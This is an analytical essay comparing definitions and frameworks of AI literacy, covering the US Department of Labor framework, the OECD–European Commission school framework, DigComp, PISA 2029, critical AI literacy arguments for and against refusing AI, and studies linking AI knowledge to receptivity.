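The U.S. Department of Labor's framework defines AI literacy as a basic set of competencies for using and evaluating AI "responsibly", and concentrates on generative AI. The definition is close to the opening of Long and Magerko's, although the framework cites only government documents. It leaves out the word "critically", which Long and Magerko used to describe how people should evaluate AI. The department says it focuses on generative AI because it is widely used and because people who mention AI often mean generative AI. So the framework mostly describes what researchers would call generative AI literacy.

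It has five content areas. Take a receptionist at a dental practice who wants a chatbot's help with a letter about missed appointments.

- Understanding AI principles means knowing that the chatbot works from statistical patterns, may answer the same request differently next time, and can be confidently wrong.
- Exploring AI uses means finding out where it helps. The department suggests trying it on a routine task and comparing the result with one's usual way of working.
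- Directing AI means telling it who the letter is for and what tone to take, supplying the practice's rules on fees, and asking for changes until the letter is right.
- Evaluating outputs means noticing that the letter threatens a £20 charge when the practice doesn't charge anything, or leaves out the phone number.
- Using AI responsibly means leaving out patients' names, following the practice's rules, and taking the blame if the letter is wrong.

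The receptionist catches the invented charge because she knows the practice. The department advises trainers to stress that AI becomes more valuable when workers bring knowledge of their subject. But it lists this advice among its seven teaching principles rather than in the five areas of AI literacy, so a training provider could cover all five areas and leave it out.

Another of these principles makes digital literacy, a device and a broadband connection prerequisites. Programmes should check whether people are ready and offer "light-touch refreshers" on using devices, apps and browsers. Digital literacy here has the narrow sense of operating a computer, as in Long and Magerko's paper, and the framework cites no research to show that it has to come first. The claim is modest, though, since a person who can't open a browser will struggle with an online course on any subject.

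The framework has no test or pass mark, and it leaves employers to decide what each job requires beyond the basics. It also treats managing AI systems as more advanced than literacy, which already looks doubtful. A receptionist who uses an AI agent to rebook appointments is managing an AI system, and she needs to know what it is allowed to change in the calendar.

### What each text expects of a person

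| | EU AI Act | US bill of 2023 | Department of Labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose literacy | Providers, deployers and affected persons | The public, through schools, colleges and libraries | Workers, job seekers and students |
| What the person can do | Deploy AI in an informed way; know its opportunities, risks and harms | Understand its principles, uses, limits and ethics | Understand, try out, direct, evaluate and responsibly use it |
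| Relation to digital literacy | Not stated | Subset | Prerequisite |
| Legal force | Binding on organisations | None, as it lapsed | Voluntary |

Only the Department of Labor's text describes skilled use in any detail, so it is the most helpful of the three for planning a course. It is also the closest to what Scribner called literacy as adaptation, because its stated aim is to prepare workers for an economy that runs on AI. It would be less useful to the triage clerk because her program needs no prompts, but its advice on evaluating outputs would help her.

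These definitions are harder to apply to a warehouse worker whose shifts are decided by a program. The Department of Labor would teach him to draft emails with AI and check the results, but its five areas mostly treat workers as people who use AI and rarely as people on whom others use it. Under the bill, he would have learned the limits of such programs, but it didn't mention what he could do about them. The EU definition covers him most clearly, as an affected person who should know about the risks and possible harm. But the Commission's guidance, as Inside Privacy describes it, requires training for people who deal with AI systems directly, so the training would go to the manager who runs the program and not to the worker.

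## School and citizen frameworks: the OECD–Commission framework and DigComp

The EU's 2026 regulation recommends two documents for helping employers, and the European Commission contributed to both. One is an AI literacy framework for schools, which the Commission published with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that also runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. The other, DigComp, is a digital competence framework for all citizens. It covers topics ranging from online search to privacy, including AI.

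The school framework was not intended for employers. Its German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), states that the framework is non-binding and doesn't offer guidance on enforcing the AI Act.

### Four domains and nineteen competences

The OECD and European Union published the final version of their framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, on 18 June 2026. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* defines AI literacy as the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. "Future-ready" could describe almost any attitude a school approves of. The second half of the definition is more specific, stating that AI literacy enables learners to engage with AI, create with it, manage it and shape it, while critically evaluating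 its benefits, risks and ethical implications. Each of these four verbs names one of the framework's domains.

| Domain | Competences | What pupils do | One of the competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Notice AI and judge what it does | Decide whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produced |
| Create with AI | 4 | Develop their own ideas with AI's help | Get feedback from generative AI and refine the results |
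| Manage AI | 4 | Divide work between people and AI | Decide whether a task suits AI at all |
| Shape AI | 4 | Examine AI systems and improve them | Test a system against set criteria |

Pupils start with Engage with AI, then study the next two domains in parallel, and need all three before they can shape AI. Few pupils come to AI in that order, although it makes sense as a plan for lessons. The OECD and European Union cite a 2025 survey by Google and Livity in which 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15, and 96% of those aged 16 to 18, used AI tools at least a few times a week.

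The competences are based on 17 statements of knowledge, seven skills (such as critical thinking and communication) and six attitudes (such as curiosity and empathy). Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, which don't correspond to ages or school years because pupils begin with different experience of AI. Ethics is included in all four domains and has no separate domain.

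The framework's publishers stress that being able to use AI tools is not the same as AI literacy, and that using the tools doesn't by itself teach the competences. The US Department of Labor's framework, by contrast, is largely about using generative AI well at work.

The OECD–Commission framework has a glossary entry for AI agents, but none of its nineteen competences or their classroom examples mentions them. The closest match is the fourth competence under Manage AI, in which advanced pupils set checkpoints, compare progress with criteria for success and change who does what. Those skills would help someone whose agent is changing prices in an online shop, but the competence doesn't cover which permissions to give an agent or how to undo its mistakes.

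### Three of the lessons

The interactive version on the framework's website, AILit Framework, has 57 classroom examples, one for each competence at each level. Many of them need no computer.

In one basic lesson, pupils work out how a machine could sort rubbish. They first discuss why sorting at random would fail. Then a classmate plays a robot and sorts pictures of rubbish by the rules the others set, until a picture fits none of them. This could be a glass jar with a plastic lid, if the rules cover only plastic bottles and glass jars. Finally, they consider how a system could use patterns in data instead of fixed rules. Like the scrambled bananas in the Austrian course of 2015, the lesson lets pupils experience what a machine does when it follows instructions, but takes far less time.

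In an intermediate lesson, the four corners of the room are labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" and "Not Sure". The teacher calls out everyday tasks, and pupils walk to the corner they think fits, defend their choice and move if someone convinces them. The lack of an answer key is a strength, because the right corner for a task like translating a letter changes as AI improves, while the reasons for wanting a person to do it may not. Without a key, a teacher can mark only the quality of the reasons.

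In an advanced lesson on data under Shape AI, the class votes on a pet, draws a bar chart, and compares the result with surveys of the year group and the whole school. Pupils discuss how a larger and more varied set of answers changes the outcome, and how an AI system's recommendation might depend on its training data. If 14 of the 25 pupils in the class want a hamster but 180 of the 300 pupils in the school want fish, a system trained on the school's data would recommend fish, which would be wrong for this class. A good teacher would point this out, because pupils could otherwise conclude that more data is always better.

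This lesson needs only a survey and a bar chart. In another lesson at the same level and in the same domain, teams design or modify a model that uses local environmental data to warn people with asthma, then test and improve it. "Advanced" therefore covers very different demands, so a school could not use the levels to compare pupils.

### What changed after the draft

The OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025) was a draft for comment. Between May and October 2025, more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries responded through a survey, focus groups and written statements. Teachers gave 41% of the survey answers, young people 3% and parents 1%.

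According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the draft's four domains contained 22 competences, three more than the final text. The draft called the fourth domain "Designing AI", but "Shape" is a more accurate word for what most pupils will do. One of the domain's four competences is still to design AI systems, while the others are to investigate, evaluate and improve them. The publishers say pupils aren't expected to develop commercial products.

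Respondents liked the content but wanted help putting it into practice, most often through steps from easier to harder, so the framework has three levels. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that people wanted a flexible classroom resource rather than a new subject. The framework is therefore a separate document but has no timetable slot of its own.

Many also thought the draft painted too positive a picture of AI. They asked for healthy scepticism, more attention to AI's environmental impact, and more on companion apps, which hold personal conversations with their users. The publishers cite a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion. The final text puts more emphasis on well-being and on AI not being human. According to Rowe, pupils should also learn that refusing to use AI can be a responsible and informed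 choice. This changes what AI literacy includes, because some questionnaires treat people who avoid AI as less literate.

This consultation is good evidence of what teachers and officials want to teach, but much weaker evidence that the nineteen competences make pupils better at dealing with AI. Much like earlier lists, this one came from literature reviews, interviews, focus groups and expert discussions. Respondents also expected the competences to stay valid as the technology changes, but some earlier lists have aged better than others.

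### AI inside DigComp

DigComp has 21 competences in five areas, which deal with information, communication, content creation, safety and problem solving. Version 2.2, published in March 2022, kept this list and added more than 250 examples of knowledge, skills and attitudes to it, over seventy of them about AI. For example, searching for information now includes knowing how to phrase a request to a voice assistant, and evaluating information includes knowing what a deepfake is. Version 2.2 predates ChatGPT, so its AI examples mostly involve systems that recommend, recognise or filter things.

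*DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025) updated the framework for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The overall structure stayed the same, and the Joint Research Centre's *DigComp 3.0* page describes it as technology-neutral, meaning the competences don't depend on particular kinds of technology. The main addition is more than 500 learning outcomes, which state in detail what a person at a given level knows or can do.

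*DigComp 3.0 Launches*, from CEPIS, a European association of computing societies, reports that AI runs through all the framework's competences, including how it works, where people encounter it, and their rights and responsibilities when dealing with it. According to SwissCore's *Europe’s new spellbook for computer wizards*, about a quarter of the framework's learning outcomes have nothing to do with AI, nearly two thirds involve it implicitly, and 13% involve it explicitly.

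About 65 of DigComp's 500 outcomes (13%) explicitly address AI. The school framework, which is devoted to AI, describes what learners should be able to do at three levels for each of 19 competences, a total of 57 descriptions. By this rough count, DigComp has at least as many explicit statements about AI as the school framework. The two kinds of statement differ in length and scope, but the counts suggest that a digital competence framework can include AI without neglecting it.

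The implicit outcomes are harder to assess. An outcome about personal data can apply to AI without naming it, because keeping your bank details off an unfamiliar website is the same habit as keeping them out of a chatbot. But the teacher has to make that connection, and one who doesn't think about chatbots can teach the outcome exactly as in 2015 and still follow DigComp.

### Judging an answer, side by side

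The ability to judge what an AI system produces is the easiest to compare because almost every definition includes it. The table shows the school framework's version of this competence beside the one in DigComp 2.2, the edition the school framework's draft was meant to complement.

| | School framework: evaluating AI outputs | DigComp 2.2: evaluating data, information and digital content |
|---|---|---|
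| The task | Decide whether to accept, revise or reject the output | Judge how credible and reliable the source and its content are |
| What can go wrong | Generative AI can invent things that are hard to tell from facts | Data may be biased, systems may repeat what you already think, and images may be deepfakes |
| How to check | Consult trusted sources and ask whether the output suits the task | Find out who is behind the information and compare sources |
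| The result | A decision, which advanced learners must justify | A judgement of credibility |

The school framework's intermediate example is a plan for a tourist visiting the pupils' home town. The teacher hands out restaurant recommendations written by an AI system. Pupils check them against other sources to see if any are outdated, wrong or invented, then use their knowledge of the town to decide whether a visitor would like the restaurants.

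A pupil who had learned only DigComp 2.2's version would do most of this, including looking up each restaurant and noticing that one had closed. But DigComp's advice to find out who is behind the information is little help with a chatbot's list, so she would have to find evidence for each restaurant separately. The school framework would also have her check whether a correct answer is useful, since a steakhouse can be open and excellent but still a bad suggestion for a vegetarian.

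The two documents describe largely the same ability, but the school framework adds knowledge of how AI fails and a final decision. For this competence, AI literacy looks like an extension of digital literacy. DigComp 3.0 probably narrows the difference, since it includes AI in every competence.

Other competences match less closely. DigComp's older headings for copyright and for choosing the right tool cover part of what the school framework includes under Create with AI and Manage AI. Deciding which steps of a project to give to a person and which to an AI system is harder to place in DigComp, as is learning to describe AI without phrases like "AI thinks".

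DigComp is more demanding than the school framework on the environment because it calls for action as well as understanding. According to the text reproduced in Ikanos' *European Digital Competence Framework DigComp 3.0*, people should be aware of the environmental impact of digital technologies and "take action to reduce such impact". In the school framework, pupils compare how AI systems use energy and natural resources, and advanced pupils analyse how individual and business decisions affect this.

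### The reasons for each design

The Commission gives four reasons for a framework on AI alone: there is no shared definition of AI literacy, school systems teach it inconsistently, people have misconceptions about AI, and few know how to teach well with it. Schleicher (2025), the OECD's education director, introduced the draft in *New AI Literacy Framework to Equip Youth in an Age of AI* with examples of how far AI has spread, such as robotic assistants for surgeons and drones that monitor crops.

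These are good reasons to teach about AI, but they don't show that it needs its own framework. A chapter of DigComp could correct misconceptions about AI. The lack of a shared definition is the strongest of the four reasons, because a ministry that wants to know what AI literacy contains would have to pick through more than 500 outcomes in DigComp, but could read the AI framework's nineteen competences in an afternoon. That is a practical advantage, though, and doesn't show that AI literacy is a separate ability.

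Kari Kivinen, one of the framework's experts, argues that engaging with AI takes more than digital skills because it also demands critical thinking, media literacy and the ability to challenge AI outputs. This is convincing if digital skills mean only operating a device. But DigComp has always included judging information, so the argument doesn't separate AI literacy from digital competence as the Commission defines it.

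The framework's diagram puts AI literacy in the middle, drawing on computer science, media literacy, digital competence, ethics, data science and design thinking. This suggests that AI literacy is neither a subset of digital competence nor simply an extension of it, since digital competence is only one of its six sources.

Hendrick, in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, objects that the technical knowledge in the definition is borrowed from mathematics, statistics and computer science, which schools already know how to teach, and that creating with AI depends on what a person is creating. The second point is right, as the chart-reading task in the GLAT study suggested. The first goes too far, because the rubbish-sorting lesson needs no statistics, and a school may teach every existing subject well without anyone explaining that a chatbot can invent a restaurant. This gap would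 justify a few lessons, perhaps in several subjects, roughly as the framework's publishers recommend.

One reason for including AI in DigComp is that many people lack basic digital skills. The Joint Research Centre's *European Commission updates its digital competence framework* (2025) reports that only 56% of adults in the EU had them in 2023, and argues that the spread of AI makes a shared understanding of digital competence more necessary. An adult who can't yet judge a website is better served by one course covering both digital skills and AI than by two separate ones. The other reason is technology neutrality. Like Gilster's loose definition of digital literacy, a technology-neutral framework needs less rewriting, but its warnings are less specific, and people who use chatbots need some specific ones.

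The Commission doesn't present the two frameworks as rivals. In practice, it seems to treat the school framework as a more detailed account of one part of what DigComp covers, although its diagram doesn't show it that way. Romina Cachia of the Joint Research Centre co-wrote DigComp 3.0 and was also in the school framework's expert group, which borrowed DigComp's way of sorting competences.

UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published a third design in 2024. Its competency framework for students has four strands (a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design), each with three levels (understanding, applying and creating), which makes twelve competencies. Ethics is a separate strand, which makes it harder to skip, whereas the OECD and the Commission spread it across their whole framework. Spreading it out makes pupils more likely to think about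 privacy while they are using a chatbot, and not only in the ethics lesson, but it depends on every teacher remembering to raise it.

### PISA 2029

PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Since 2012 it has also included an "innovative" domain, according to Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029*. This domain was learning in the digital world in 2025 and will be media and AI literacy in 2029, when the main subject is reading.

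*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) presents the first draft of the plan for this test. The test covers the competences people need to engage effectively, ethically and responsibly with digital content, media platforms and AI systems. These include media literacy, which the OECD defines as the ability to access, understand, analyse and create media while reflecting on their effects on people, institutions and society. The school framework contributes to the test but covers only AI.

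In *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age*, Piacentini and Vargas-Madriz pair media literacy with AI literacy because misinformation, algorithmically tailored feeds and generative AI are converging, and young people meet them on the same screen. The OECD has thus put AI literacy in a third place, next to media literacy. The pairing suits a pupil who sees a fake video in a feed much better than one who uses AI to plan a chemistry project.

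According to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*, pupils will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools. Having pupils perform tasks rather than just rate themselves is a big advantage, because self-ratings predict test scores poorly. Under the school framework, pupils should know that an AI system may answer the same input differently each time. But a fair international test needs every pupil to face comparable answers, so its designers will probably have to restrict the simulated tool's answers. That would make it easier to test whether pupils can judge an answer than whether they can get a better one by explaining what they need.

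Such a test can settle a definition through its scoring rules. In a hypothetical task, a post claims that the town's tap water is unsafe and a simulated chatbot agrees. One pupil questions the chatbot, finds that it has no source, and opens the water company's test results. Another ignores the chatbot and goes straight to the test results. Both reach the right answer, but the second pupil's marks depend on what the scoring rewards. Rewarding skilful use of the chatbot makes avoiding AI a weakness, while rewarding only the conclusion means the test doesn't measure how well pupils use AI. Researchers disagree about this, but the scoring guide has to set one rule, which will apply to pupils in every participating country.

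The choice matters because governments act on PISA results. After Germany did badly in the first round, published in 2001, its states agreed on national education standards. If a country comes near the bottom in media and AI literacy, its ministry will probably ask schools to teach what the test measured, and textbook publishers and teacher trainers will cover it too. They can all do this before scholars agree on a definition. Long and Magerko's list became close to a standard without support from any ministry.

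The effect could be weaker than for reading. The innovative domain changes each round, so countries may not see whether they have improved, and governments can opt out of it. The OECD has also published its draft three years before the test, which gives critics time to object. A large performance test would benefit researchers by giving them common data. Since many of the same pupils also take the reading test, researchers could check whether media and AI literacy is much more than careful reading.

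The greatest risk is in the contested details. Under the school framework, pupils should know that AI lacks "emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality" and only simulates them in its outputs. Some researchers would object that a system that proves new research-level theorems has some originality. The statement does no harm as a topic for class discussion, but if a test turned it into a question with one right answer, a pupil with a good argument against it would lose a mark.

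## Critical AI literacy and the dispute over purpose

Whoever writes the PISA scoring guide must decide how to score a pupil who ignores the chatbot. Writers who use the term "critical AI literacy" think most definitions of AI literacy already favour using AI.

Suppose a company offers a school a free homework chatbot. Under most definitions, AI-literate pupils would write clear requests, check the answers and keep personal details to themselves. Under critical AI literacy, they would also ask who built the chatbot, why it is free, whose writing it was trained on, who loses out if the school then cuts its tutors, and whether the school should say no.

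### Consumers and agents

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge*, argue that the usual definitions train "consumers" of AI. They draw on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who criticised teaching that deposits knowledge in passive students and so prepares them to adapt to the world rather than change it. They also draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power and knowledge always shape each other. Chatbots learn largely from published, English-language and Western text, so their answers can make some views look like plain fact and leave out others, such as knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth. A consumer gets accurate answers from such a system, while an "agent" also understands why it answers as it does and has some say in how society governs it.

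Their own framework has three parts, including contextual use and critical interrogation. Contextual use means using AI for your own purposes while knowing what shaped its answers. Critical interrogation means examining whose assumptions those answers contain. In one exercise, "counter-prompting", a pupil would ask the homework chatbot for the usual explanation of a war, then for a dissenting one, then for the perspectives missing from its training data. The last step needs care because a chatbot can be wrong about its training data.

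Participatory governance means knowing how governments regulate AI and taking part, for instance by answering a public consultation or organising at work. Lund and Teel mention the consultation on the EU's AI Act, which drew over 400 responses from civil society groups, academics and affected communities, very few for a union of about 450 million people. It is debatable whether taking part belongs in a literacy, since a person who reads well but never votes isn't illiterate. However, Scribner's "literacy as power" comes close to what Lund and Teel want.

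Lund and Teel illustrate their complaint with four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They find no substantial treatment of who chooses the training data or how people can take part in governing AI. The complaint fits the Department of Labor's framework best, since its five areas mostly treat workers as users. It fits the Commission and OECD framework less well. Lund and Teel cite a 2025 article written when that framework was still a draft, and the final version accepts that refusing AI can be a responsible choice.

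Lund and Teel also claim that the institutions writing AI literacy curricula are typically the same ones that create AI systems. That would be a serious conflict of interest, but their examples don't support the claim, because none of the four frameworks comes from an AI company. Lund and Teel grant that ordinary skills, such as spotting invented facts and protecting one's privacy, are valuable, and they want to add to these skills rather than replace them.

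### "Neither for nor against"

American teachers of writing and literature had already proposed a milder version. *Building a Culture for Generative AI Literacy* (Adisa, Byrd and colleagues, 2024) is a working paper written for a joint task force of the Modern Language Association, whose members study language and literature, and the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an organisation of college writing teachers. It did not go through either organisation's formal approval. The paper describes critical AI literacy as a combination of skills and attitudes, such as doubting, asking questions, paying attention to context and having "an awareness of power". The culture that Adisa and colleagues want to build around it would be "neither for nor against the use of AI".

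The working paper has twelve learning outcomes for students. For instance, a student should be able to explain why she did or didn't use AI for an essay, and to notice when relying on it stops her from learning. Most of the outcomes would fit into a list of generative AI competencies. Only the privacy outcome addresses who benefits and who loses when a company makes money from users' inputs or outputs. Questions of power come up more in the advice to teachers and universities, which covers biased admissions software and research done without the people it affects. So even a document written to promote critical AI literacy gives students mostly advice on careful use. One reason may be disagreement within the MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force on Writing and AI. Its *Actionable AI in the Humanities Classroom* (2025) reports that members' views ranged from "enthusiastic adoption to skeptical resistance".

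Adisa and colleagues ask universities to respect a teacher's informed decision to keep AI out of a course, but they acknowledge the drawbacks. If a professor with a permanent job opts out, the work of teaching students to use AI responsibly passes to someone else, perhaps an instructor on a one-year contract who is less free to refuse. Teachers who opt out may also be at a disadvantage when they apply for jobs or are evaluated. Adisa and colleagues warn that "ignoring" generative AI is not sustainable, because students without guidance may use it uncritically. They also worry that by producing guidance for tools teachers never asked for, they are giving in to those tools.

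### The case for refusing

Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. The eighteen academics, most of them in the Netherlands, compare AI with tobacco, combustion engines and social media, which people adopted uncritically and later regretted. They object that companies bundle chatbots with software universities already use, that nobody consulted staff or students, and that rejecting AI in teaching and research "is not considered a valid position". In an open letter in June 2025, they had called on their employers to reverse course. In the later, published version of the article, they also reject the idea that students "all need to use AI", which they count among the AI industry's ways of framing the subject.

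In a separate 2025 article, Guest's group names five critical AI literacies: conceptual clarity, critical thinking, decoloniality, respecting expertise and slow science. None of them requires using an AI system. Downes objects that one could just as well build a list from gender equality, peace, ecological thinking, fairness and global equity. He has a point, since most of the five would be good advice at a university with no AI, and they describe how scholars should behave more than what anyone should know about AI. Conceptual clarity is the easiest to apply to the school's chatbot, because pupils could ask what the company means by calling its product "intelligent".

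The sharpest disagreement is about the comparison with smoking. Cognitive Bleed's *"Uncritical AI Adoption" vs. the Gain Equation* quotes the end of the 2025 article, which tells academics and students that they "can choose not to use these technologies", much as people quit smoking and demanded that governments regulate the tobacco industry. Replication Index's *Against the "Against"* (2025), a reply its author wrote with ChatGPT's help, argues that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical, and that careful use can speed up learning and sharpen thinking.

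Smoking is harmful however carefully a person does it, and some of the harms that critics attribute to AI are similar. Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)* project, which cites Guest's work, lists harms to the climate, to artists and to exploited workers. Checking every answer doesn't reduce a pupil's electricity use or help the artists. But the project also lists misinformation and professionals losing their skills, and the comparison with tobacco is misleading for these harms because careful habits can reduce them. The case for refusing to use AI is strongest where it rests on harms that skill can't reduce, since the reply that people can use AI critically doesn't address those harms.

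### Judging what one doesn't use

Supporters of AI in education also argue that people who refuse to use it can't judge it. The Dawsonite's *What We Must Do About AI In Education* quotes a 2025 manifesto in which Hazel Farrell and Ken McCarthy write that students "must learn with GenAI before they can question it". It also describes a critique that rejects this view on the grounds that people can judge AI critically without having used it.

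The critique is right that people can consider many questions about AI without using it, just as a citizen can have a sound opinion on pesticides without spraying any. A pupil who wants to know what a company does with essays submitted to its homework chatbot might find out from the company's terms, but not from using the chatbot.

First-hand use matters more for knowing what AI can do. Adisa and colleagues told students in 2024 that chatbots don't usually ask probing questions, but many now do. A Radboud University news item on the work of Guest and colleagues says that AI can't produce real academic work, which is false, since AI systems now prove theorems at research level. People who rarely use AI can easily hold opinions about its abilities that are two years out of date. Such mistakes weaken the critics' case, which doesn't depend on them, because a company can have too much power over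 a university whether its product works badly or well. First-hand use has limits too, because people who use a chatbot daily can still fail to notice its invented sources.

Another argument concerns work. Adisa and colleagues, though cautious, expect AI literacy to matter in the job market, and the Department of Labor's framework starts from that assumption. A student who refuses AI on principle may be at a disadvantage when an employer expects her to use it. This would probably harm a wealthy student less than a classmate who needs the first job on offer.

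Lund and Teel unintentionally strengthen this argument. They object that the best models go to paying subscribers, and that educated people gain more from AI because they know how to question it. A researcher with deep knowledge of a field can use AI to speed up sophisticated work, while someone with little education gets answers to questions. This inequality is unfair only if using AI well is valuable. It is hard to argue both that poorer pupils deserve better access to AI and that everyone would be better off without it, and writers on critical AI literacy disagree about which position to take.

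### The grid of 124 studies

Gu and Ericson's review shows how much researchers teach people to use AI and neglect the rest. They combine their three senses of literacy and three views of AI into a grid of nine cells, and a study can fall into more than one. The examples below come from the studies they reviewed.

| | Functional | Critical | Indirectly beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical detail** | Pupils train a program to steer a robot car (the most crowded pairing) | Machine-learning lessons meant to educate critical citizens | Lessons on how face recognition works, to encourage creative thinking |
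| **Tool** | Students practise writing prompts for ChatGPT (crowded since 2023) | A card activity about questioning AI tools (thin) | Children make music with AI, to interest them in science and art |
| **Sociocultural** | A list of AI's social effects, for employees (rare on its own) | Pupils work out whom an automated decision affects (common) | Nothing with this as its main purpose |

In 2021, Irene Lee and colleagues described a workshop they had taught to 31 middle school pupils, 87% of them from groups underrepresented in science and technology. Each unit of the curriculum covers how a technique such as supervised learning works, how it can produce biased results, which everyday technologies use it, and what careers exist in AI. The subject matter is therefore both technical and sociocultural. The purpose is both critical and functional, because Lee's group wanted "informed citizens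 and critical consumers" as well as "AI-empowered workers". Tests before and after the workshop showed gains in knowledge of machine learning, interest in AI careers and concern about ethical problems such as bias.

Such overlaps make the totals easy to misread. Of the 88 studies with a functional purpose, 63 also treat AI as technical detail, but these include workshops like Lee's, so the figure does not show that researchers mostly train future engineers. Only six studies taught schoolchildren almost nothing but machine learning for purely functional reasons. The largest group, with 34 studies, taught schoolchildren how AI works and then used this to discuss its effects on society.

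Gu and Ericson found about as many critical studies as functional ones throughout the period, which goes against the claim that AI literacy leaves criticism out. The gap is in teaching about AI as a tool, where only two studies included lessons designed specifically to make students more critical of AI tools. These were the card activity and a set of ethics modules, and neither had been used in a classroom.

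Generative AI made this gap matter more. Three studies treated AI purely as a tool in 2023, and 19 did so in the first seven months of 2024, 40% of that year's total. Most of these were about university students, and seven of the 22 concentrated on writing prompts. Courses that combined technical and social topics without generative AI fell from half of all studies in 2021 to 15% in 2024. Their number only fell from nine to seven, but the field grew. Another 25 studies combined the view of AI as a tool with other views, for example by showing pupils ChatGPT's obvious mistakes and discussing the causes.

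The complaint about training users therefore fits universities after 2022 much better than schools. Every study that taught only AI's social effects was for schoolchildren, although university students can vote and will soon be looking for work. The review's search ended in July 2024 and excluded training for employees and teachers, so it can't show whether workplace courses focus even more on use, though they may well do so.

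Studies with an indirect purpose first appeared in 2023, with six that year and twelve by July 2024. In three of them, children of about four played with social robots. The researchers acknowledged that children this young hardly understand AI, and their aims included giving the children favourable attitudes to it. Calling this literacy is odd, because a child can like a robot without having learned anything about it.

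The review's critical column is also broader than Lund and Teel's idea of critical literacy. Gu and Ericson include both citizens who weigh up regulation and people who judge an AI product and use it responsibly. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) examines the second kind of judgement by looking at how students evaluate AI's suggestions. It lists signs of critical engagement, such as noticing a response's limits, comparing alternatives, and changing the output to suit the context. A pupil could do all of this with the homework chatbot without asking why it was free. In Lund and Teel's terms, some of the studies in the critical column would still count as training consumers.

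### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

People who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, according to *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). This counts against defining AI literacy as readiness to use AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel also polled four groups, and in each, between 64% and 74% predicted that people who know more about AI would be keener to use it. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

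Tully and colleagues found the opposite in six of their seven studies, and in half of the seventh. They used two tests with right and wrong answers. One had 25 questions, mostly drawn from teaching materials. For the other, Claude and ChatGPT each wrote a question for each of Long and Magerko's seventeen competencies, and the researchers picked the better of each pair.

The article reports regression coefficients on different scales, which are hard to compare. Where a study has one predictor, its t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) converts to a correlation:

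r = t / √(t² + df)

df is the number of people, or countries, minus two. For the 234 students, t was −3.62, so r = −3.62 / √(13.1 + 232) = −0.23. A negative r means that people with lower scores were more open to AI.

| Who | Openness to AI | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Survey answers about AI's benefits and trust in AI companies | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for writing assignments | −0.23 |
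| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 adults representative of the US | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The figure for countries is the largest and the least convincing. It measures AI literacy with an index of each country's AI talent, which counts things like AI-related job titles and programming activity, so it is weak evidence about ordinary citizens. The link also shrank by about 40% once the researchers controlled for how developed each country is. Among individuals, the effect is modest. In the US sample, people who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly had, on average, a preference for AI about one point lower on a seven-point scale. AI literacy accounted for about 10%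 of the differences between people in that sample, and about 0.5% in the weakest study.

Tully and colleagues explain this by arguing that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who can't see how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may conclude that it has a sense of humour, feel awe, and want to use it. People with lower scores agreed more often with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", but in the US sample this feeling accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between lower scores and wanting to use AI. Confidence in AI didn't explain their enthusiasm either, because they thought it less capable and less ethical, and feared it more.

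The last study, with 1,006 members of a consumer panel, is the most informative. Half considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. The other half considered related tasks that don't, such as checking the piece's sources. People who got three more of the 17 questions right were about 0.36 points less inclined towards AI on the seven-point scale for the first set of tasks, and about 0.24 points more inclined towards it for the second.

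None of this shows that teaching people about AI puts them off it. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything. In Lee's workshop, knowledge and interest in AI careers rose together. The surveys are also a few years old. The students saw writing from a ChatGPT model that is now long out of date, and people may find chatbots less magical now that they use them every day.

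Klein-Avraham and colleagues' test of Israeli adults broadly agrees with Tully and colleagues' findings, since people who knew more about some aspects of AI trusted it less. Results from Wang and colleagues' scale, the AILS, seem to conflict with those findings. Higher AILS scores are associated with daily AI use, while Tully and colleagues' 401 online workers used AI more if they scored lower. The conflict may only be apparent, because the AILS asks people to rate themselves. Self-ratings are barely related to test scores, and anyone who uses a chatbot every day is likely to feel good at it.

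So openness to AI is a poor sign of AI literacy, and questionnaires that award points for positive feelings, like the one by Liu and colleagues, may give people higher scores for being in awe of AI. Refusing AI altogether isn't a sign of literacy either, since people who knew more were more willing to let AI check sources. They seem to distinguish more between tasks, which is a better fit for definitions that include deciding when to use AI than for those that mainly cover how to use it.

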